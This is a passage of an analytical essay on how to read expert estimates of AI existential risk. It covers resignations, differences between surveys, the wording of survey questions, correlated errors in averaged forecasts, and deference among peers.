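Staying doesn't show low concern either, since Evan Hubinger remained at Anthropic despite his high estimate. He and Coxon could agree on the risk but disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company. The number of resignations therefore depends on people's savings and their opinions of their employers, as well as on their risk estimates.

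Sincerity is also weak evidence of accuracy. In 1844, some followers of the American preacher William Miller left their crops in the fields because they expected Christ to return that October. They made a real sacrifice for a belief that turned out to be false. A legislator who already accepted that Coxon believed his warning should not raise their own estimate just because he gave up money for it, unless he had learned something in his job that outsiders could not see.

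Employees of AI companies see unreleased models and internal test results, so a resignation over safety may reflect evidence the public lacks. But colleagues with similar access reached different conclusions, and the public hears mainly from those who leave in alarm. A former employee's account of a specific event, such as a failed test or a warning that managers ignored, is more useful to outsiders than the resignation itself, because other people who worked there can confirm or deny it.

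## What wide disagreement among safety researchers implies

Safety researchers can disagree about the danger of AI, as can employees of one AI company who have similar access to its models. Answers at the 2026 summit ranged from 5% to 95%. The typical answer also varies with the group. Surveys in August 2020 and May 2021 went to several of the same organisations, but the median was 10% in the first and 30% on the broader question in the second.

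### Two surveys, nine months apart

Both surveys included researchers at MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and Open Philanthropy. If anything, the 2020 question should have produced higher estimates, because it counted every existential catastrophe that AI helped to cause, including wars and deliberate misuse. The 2021 question counted only catastrophes caused by AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them intended.

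The 2021 respondents also answered a narrower question, about the future turning out drastically worse because humanity did too little technical safety research. Their answers differed greatly by employer:

| 2021 respondents | People | Too little safety research: mean | Median | AI not doing what deployers intended: mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Another named employer | 22 | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
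| No employer named | 17 | Not reported | Not reported | 45% | 35% |
| Everyone | 44 | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

In the 2021 survey, 19% of the respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI, compared with 2% in the 2020 survey. If MIRI's share had been 2% in 2021, that group's mean risk estimate would have been about 29% instead of 37%. If the respondents who didn't name an employer had a similar mix, MIRI's larger share would account for about half of the 17-point gap between the two surveys' means.

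If five or six of the 17 people who named no employer also worked at MIRI, that would explain the group's high average. It would also mean that 10 or 11 of the 17 MIRI researchers on the mailing list replied, compared with about a third of everyone else. That is possible, since the organiser was their colleague, but other people with high estimates may have preferred not to identify themselves.

The many low options on the 2020 answer list probably mattered less. The middle option was 20%, so anyone drawn to the middle of the list would have chosen twice the actual median. The mailing lists also differed. The 2020 survey included policy institutes and small groups that studied advanced AI among other subjects, and the 2021 survey added OpenAI and DeepMind, though no respondent named DeepMind as an employer. OpenAI's respondents averaged 21%, so they didn't push the result up. Nobody can tell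 how much the organiser's known pessimism affected the results.

Wording had a large effect on estimates even within the 2021 survey. The same 22 people from other named employers gave a median of 10% on one question and 26% on the other. They had reason to answer differently, since a company can ignore good safety research. One respondent gave 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but far from enough.

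Safety researchers' estimates were closer to machine learning researchers' in the 2020 survey than at the 2026 summit. The 2020 respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 50 years at a median of 5% and a mean of 12%. Machine learning researchers in 2023 gave a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% for the next 100 years. With no time limit, the safety researchers' median was 10%, twice the machine learning researchers' figure. The gap between the two professions is therefore not fixed. The fivefold gap at the 2026 summit may come partly from who was invited and partly from advances in AI between 2020 and 2026.

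### How much of the disagreement is verbal

People who give very different numbers may be answering different questions. King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, points out that the term can mean the chance that AI kills us within ten years or within two centuries, or the chance that we would die soon after someone built human-level AI. Someone who thinks such AI is unlikely this century could consistently give 1% for the first and 60% for the last. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that there is no standard method for producing the number.

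Existential catastrophe has no agreed definition either. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys several, including some based on lost potential and others on lost expected value. This mattered in 2021, when the question was about a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The organiser would have counted the loss of a tenth of humanity's potential, while Toby Ord, a philosopher who helped to popularise the idea of existential risk, counts only the loss of most of it. The organiser had left the threshold vague because it doesn't matter in the many feared scenarios that destroy nearly everything. But it matters a great deal for respondents who expect a mediocre future rather than a ruined one.

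Several respondents said their answer depended on how they interpreted the question. One gave 50% but would have given about 15% on a narrower interpretation. Another gave 56% but would have given 38% if they had taken the question literally. Attendees at the 2026 summit disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One excluded a future in which humanity deliberately hands over to a successor species that keeps many human values. Another asked how much control most people have over their own time even today.

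Such differences can change an answer by a factor of two or three, but they can't explain the whole range. The most worried person in the 2021 survey gave 98% and 96%, and would have lowered the second figure only to 85% under a different reading of the question. The least worried gave about 2% on both questions but put the chance that humans ever build artificial general intelligence at 94%, so the two disagreed about what would happen after someone built it.

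Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive don't explain much of the disagreement either. Summit attendees who expected it sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation.

### Whether the numbers are too unreliable for policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the disagreement that governments should disregard the estimates. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. An insurer uses past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. An astronomer can calculate the odds of a large asteroid impact from physics and the record of small ones, but nobody has a comparable model of AI companies and governments. That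 leaves personal judgment, which varied widely in the 2022 tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a good record on other questions, if it is of ordinary length, wouldn't show whether a forecaster greatly exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, but never goes below 1%, even for events with a one-in-a-million chance. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

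The huge numbers come from mixing rare events with ordinary ones. On a test made up only of very unlikely events, someone who gives each a 1% chance should expect about three in 300 to happen. If the 1% were right and the events were independent, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none, so seeing none would be fairly strong evidence of exaggeration. Such a test is practical, but it wouldn't show whether skill at judging rare floods or bank failures carries over to AI, which is a harder question.

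Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is stronger. A state that restricts what people may build owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and "these experts feel it is 10%" is a poor one. Officials also interpret such numbers differently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her own 15% estimate as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should avoid restricting AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

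In a comment on the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that good policies should also work if the risk is high. Another critic complained that the essay gives reasons why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. Narayanan and Kapoor did this deliberately, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to limit others' freedom. That is a defensible view about government, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller, so a legislator who accepts it should still describe the risk as unknown rather than negligible.

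Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends numerical risk estimates in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. She argues that everyone acts on some view of the future, and that probabilities express it more clearly than words like "negligible". Her example is a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million and sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day. If that happened, the sceptic would raise the estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of arriving at one in a thousand makes the current risk at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's estimate. The inconsistency supports Hickman's case, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had called both events "very unlikely".

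She also describes how Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine from 34% in December 2021 to 70% two weeks before it happened, while newspapers contradicted one another. This shows that forecasts are useful for questions that will soon have answers, but it is much weaker support for estimates of extinction, which nobody will be able to score.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* (February 2026) makes a more technical version of the pessimistic argument. It argues that each year without a catastrophe fits the theory that AI will kill everyone about as well as the theory that it won't, so the evidence never forces people with different starting estimates to agree. The same news can even move their estimates further apart. If a new model finds many unknown security flaws, one person may raise their estimate because AI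 abilities seem to be growing faster than our control over them, while another may lower theirs because they expect the warning to make regulators act.

This describes the present quite well, but the post goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI would settle nothing. Suppose someone predicts a 90% chance that superintelligence will kill everyone within ten years of its creation. If everyone is still alive after those ten years, that outcome had a 10% chance under this prediction and a nearly 100% chance under the theory that the machines are safe. The evidence would favour safety by about ten to one. The argument holds mainly before anyone builds superintelligence, which is unfortunately when governments have to decide.

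### What averaging can and cannot remove

A defender of the estimates can accept that each one is a rough guess and still put some trust in their average, because if some people guess too high and others too low, their errors partly cancel. Hickman compares a crowd of forecasters to a set of models whose results a scientist combines.

Each researcher's estimate can be treated as the sum of three parts: the estimate an unbiased person would reach from all the available evidence, an error shared by the whole group, and an error specific to that researcher. Averaging the estimates reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged.

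Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula. If *J* experts have errors with a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth as much as

*n* = *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*)

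independent experts. For the 59 summit respondents and a correlation of 0.3, this is 59 / (1 + 58 × 0.3), or about 3.2.

The same assumption changes the standard error, the typical size of the error in an average. If errors are independent, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, which is 24.2 / √59, or about 3 points. With a correlation of 0.3, shared error makes up 30% of the total error variance. Shared error shifts all the estimates together, so the standard deviation of 24.2 points reflects only the other 70%. The shared variance is then 24.2² × 0.3 / 0.7, which gives the shared error a standard deviation of about 16 points. Combining this with the 3 points of individual error gives a standard error that is still about 16 points.

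| Correlation between errors | Equivalent independent experts | Standard error with 59 people | Standard error with 590 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 3.2 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 8.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 0.3 | 3.2 | 16.2 points | 15.9 points |
| 0.39 | 2.5 | 19.6 points | 19.4 points |

A summit ten times as large would therefore hardly have helped, and nobody could detect the problem by looking at the answers. They would scatter around 34% in the same way whether the evidence supports 34% and the group has no shared error, or the evidence supports 14% and everyone has absorbed the same 20-point exaggeration from the same essays.

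Nobody can measure how correlated researchers' errors about AI risk are, because that would require knowing the right answer. The 0.39 in the table comes from *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025), a study of 40 expert panels on questions from their own fields whose answers were known or later became known. It is the average correlation between experts' errors, found by comparing their forecasts with the true values. Broomell and Budescu list much higher figures from other fields, such as 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, but those are correlations between the forecasts themselves. Competent doctors agree about which patients are sickest because they are all partly right. Cooke's figure is a better guide to how correlated experts' errors are, and it suggests that 0.3 is not an extreme assumption for people who read the same papers and often know one another.

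The calculation applies to machine learning researchers too. Estimates from the 655 who answered the 100-year question had a standard deviation of 22.2 points. The standard error of their average would be about one point if their errors were independent, but nearly 15 points if their errors had a correlation of 0.3. That is almost as large as the safety leaders' standard error, so having eleven times as many respondents would make the machine learning researchers' average hardly any more accurate. If each group had its own shared error of this size, their averages could easily differ by 20 points even if neither group understood the evidence better.

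The same caution applies to the 241 language models whose answers Kauk compared with the human survey. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites findings that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models. The 241 models' agreement on 10% may therefore reflect only a few independent opinions, and those probably draw heavily on what people had written.

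Averaging still has some value when errors are shared. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found in *When Is a Crowd Wise?* that a crowd's average nearly always beats a member picked from it, even if the whole crowd is biased. A legislator should therefore prefer the summit's average to one famous attendee's figure, though both could be 20 points too high. In Cooke's panels, however, averaging the experts' central estimates was barely better than choosing an expert at random, and larger panels did not have smaller average errors. Those results depend heavily on a few enormous misses about quantities with no upper limit, and misses that large can't happen with percentages.

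Davis-Stober and colleagues also found that the most useful person to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others, even if that person is somewhat less skilled. Ten well-informed sceptics would have added more to the summit than another hundred guests from the same circle. But low correlation is not desirable in itself, because agreement can come from good evidence as well as from a shared mistake. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts who make fewer careless mistakes agree more closely, because less random noise separates them.

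### Mean, median or odds

Anyone who combines the estimates must also choose a method, such as the mean, the median or the geometric mean of odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9. The geometric mean of odds multiplies the odds from all n people together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

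Suppose five researchers estimate the risk at 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 40% and 90%. The table shows how the summary changes if one of them gives a different answer, or if the two least worried don't take part.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 5%, 10%, 40%, 90% | 29% | 10% | 11% |
| The lowest becomes one in a million | 29% | 10% | 3% |
| The highest becomes 99% | 31% | 10% | 17% |
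| The two lowest are missing | 47% | 40% | 47% |

The arithmetic mean barely changes if a sceptic puts the risk at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, but the geometric mean of odds falls by nearly three-quarters. The geometric mean also fails if anyone is certain. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists the AI researcher Yann LeCun at 0%, and including him would bring the result for any group to zero, unless somebody else was certain of doom, which would leave the result undefined.

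The right way to combine estimates depends on why people disagree. Suppose a legislator has two advisers, who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% and 40%, and thinks that one of them understands AI and the other doesn't, but can't tell which. For the legislator, the chance is then the mean, 20.5%. If instead both advisers are interpreting the same evidence with some error, there is a stronger case for the geometric mean of odds, which gives about 8%. It also has the advantage that if an incident doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds double too, which is not generally true of the mean.

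The choice of average has affected published estimates. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's prize contest, argued that simple means are misleading when people's uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and estimated the risk at about 1.6%. One reader thought the essay vastly overstated how confident anyone should be in geometric means. The author agreed there was a reasonable case for simple means too, but still considered the geometric mean of odds a sensible default for this problem. For deciding how much to spend on prevention, the simple mean is usually the safer choice, because a 20.5% chance of disaster calls for the same precautions however the legislator arrived at it.

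None of the methods corrects for people missing from the sample. Removing the two lowest estimates quadruples both the median and the geometric mean of odds, which changes the result much more than switching between those two methods does.

### Whether a wide spread rules out conformity

Safety researchers' disagreement is some evidence that they think for themselves. If they lost grants or friends for departing from an accepted risk estimate, most of their answers should be close together. Estimates at the summit had a standard deviation of 24.2 points, slightly larger than the 22.2 points among machine learning researchers on the most similar question.

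Safety researchers also disagree about how a catastrophe would happen. In the 2020 survey, respondents assumed that AI had caused one and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. The scenarios included a single hostile superintelligence, many AI systems gradually gaining influence, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios. The typical respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69% had become less convinced of the superintelligence scenario, although it was the most famous account of the danger.

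Wide disagreement among safety researchers makes it hard to believe that the field simply repeats what its founders taught. A critic could answer that people who agree on the conclusion but disagree about the reasons may have started from the conclusion. That suspicion is fair, but the same pattern would appear if there were several independent routes to disaster, and someone who believes in many routes should give a high overall estimate of the risk.

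Conformity could also leave the overall spread wide if researchers belong to several circles, each with its own expected answer. The 2021 results partly fit this. MIRI's averages were far above everyone else's, and at least four people at the Future of Humanity Institute answered 10% or very close to it on both questions. But people with similar views may also choose to work together, so these results don't show that anyone gave in to pressure. Field's two clusters of belief among AI experts could likewise come from social influence or from sorting.

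Alternatively, a community might tolerate any answer above some minimum, so people would feel free to say 20% or 80% but not 0.5%. Nobody at the summit answered below 5%. Such a minimum would produce that result, but so would self-selection or the guest list.

Missing low answers also hide part of the range of informed opinion. In the invented example, the highest estimate is 900 times the lowest. Without the two least worried people, the ratio falls to nine, even though the standard deviation rises slightly, from about 37 to 40 points. Differences among very low estimates barely affect the standard deviation, which is measured in percentage points, but they can determine whether the risk is a top priority for government or a minor one.

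Real surveys show a similar contrast. The middle half of the summit's answers ran from 14% to 50%, a factor of less than four. Among the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, the middle half ran from 0.25% to 12%, a factor of 48. The comparison is rough because the questions and the groups differed. Still, someone who had seen only the summit's results would greatly overestimate how much informed people agree.

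### Moving towards other people's estimates

A researcher's risk estimate may reflect only her own reasoning, or it may also account for disagreement from able colleagues. *Independent impression*, an entry in an online reference work for effective altruists, defines the term as a belief formed without deferring to anyone else's. An all-things-considered estimate takes other people's beliefs into account. A researcher whose own reasoning leads to 60% might give 30% all things considered, because most of the people she respects give lower estimates.

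*The Economics of p(doom)* lists Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as about 50%, while Axios reports it as 10% to 20%. Both figures could be accurate if one is his own view and the other takes his colleagues' opinions into account.

Mixing the two kinds of answers is a problem for anyone who averages them. If all 59 attendees had moved halfway towards the group's mean before answering, the mean would have stayed the same, but the spread and the usual standard error would have halved. The result would have looked twice as precise without anyone having learned anything about AI. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites an experiment in which people who saw one another's estimates converged without becoming more accurate.

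The summit's attendees can't each have moved their answers halfway toward the group's average. If they had, their original answers would have had a standard deviation of about 48 points, which is impossible for percentages with a mean of 34%, even if every answer is 0% or 100%. Either the attendees mostly gave their own views or they deferred to different people.

Philosophers have asked how far people should defer in such cases. A standard example is two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Each knows that the other is just as good at arithmetic. Most people think that both should become less confident until they have checked. Philosophers call the friends epistemic peers, meaning that they have the same evidence and comparable ability. On the conciliatory view, peers who disagree should move their opinions towards each other, and the strongest version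 of this view gives both opinions equal weight. Defenders of the steadfast view reply that if one friend added correctly, the other's mistake gives her no reason to abandon the right answer. Philosophers have not settled the debate, which the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* describes as "a mere infant" compared with most of the subjects it covers.

Experts are never exactly equal, so much depends on whom a researcher accepts as a peer. A researcher who puts the risk at 80% may say that a colleague at 5% has missed the main argument and so doesn't count as a peer. If his low estimate is her only evidence that he missed it, she has assumed that she is right. Conciliatory philosophers usually ask people to judge a peer's reliability independently of the disputed question. By that standard, the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration have a good claim to be peers, since they could list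 the other side's best arguments and most had strong forecasting records.

Two groups that agree to split the difference can still reach very different estimates, depending on how they calculate the midpoint. The concerned side finished that project at a median of 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%. The midpoint in percentage points is about 10%, and the sceptics would have to raise their estimate more than eightyfold to reach it. Using the geometric mean of odds, the midpoint is about 1.7%, which would require the concerned participants to cut their estimate by more than 90%.

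Deference also works badly when people misjudge what others think. Before the 2021 results came out, one person gave an all-things-considered estimate of 4% on the narrower question and predicted that the respondents' median would be 6%, but it was 20%. That person expected the respondents to know much more about the subject, so the result was a reason to raise the estimate, though perhaps not by much, because so many of the answers came from MIRI.

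People disagree about whether deferring improves decisions. In a discussion titled *Ingroup Deference*, one participant suggested that nobody should want to get the probabilities wrong, and another replied that people should very rarely base decisions on all-things-considered probabilities, which take other people's opinions into account. They may both be right about different decisions. When a field needs someone to explore an unpopular idea, it helps if a few researchers follow their own arguments. A legislator who hears from only one researcher should ask for the all-things-considered estimate, since otherwise the opinions of everyone who disagrees are left out, but one who plans to combine fifty answers should ask for independent estimates.

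None of the three surveys of safety researchers asked whether people's estimates took their colleagues' views into account. A reader of the 2021 results suggested asking for both independent and all-things-considered estimates, and expected the all-things-considered ones to lie closer together. If a future summit confirmed this, the organisers would learn how much disagreement remains after people allow for one another's views. If the two sets of estimates were about equally spread, that would suggest safety researchers give their colleagues' estimates very little weight, which an outsider would want to know before relying on their estimates.
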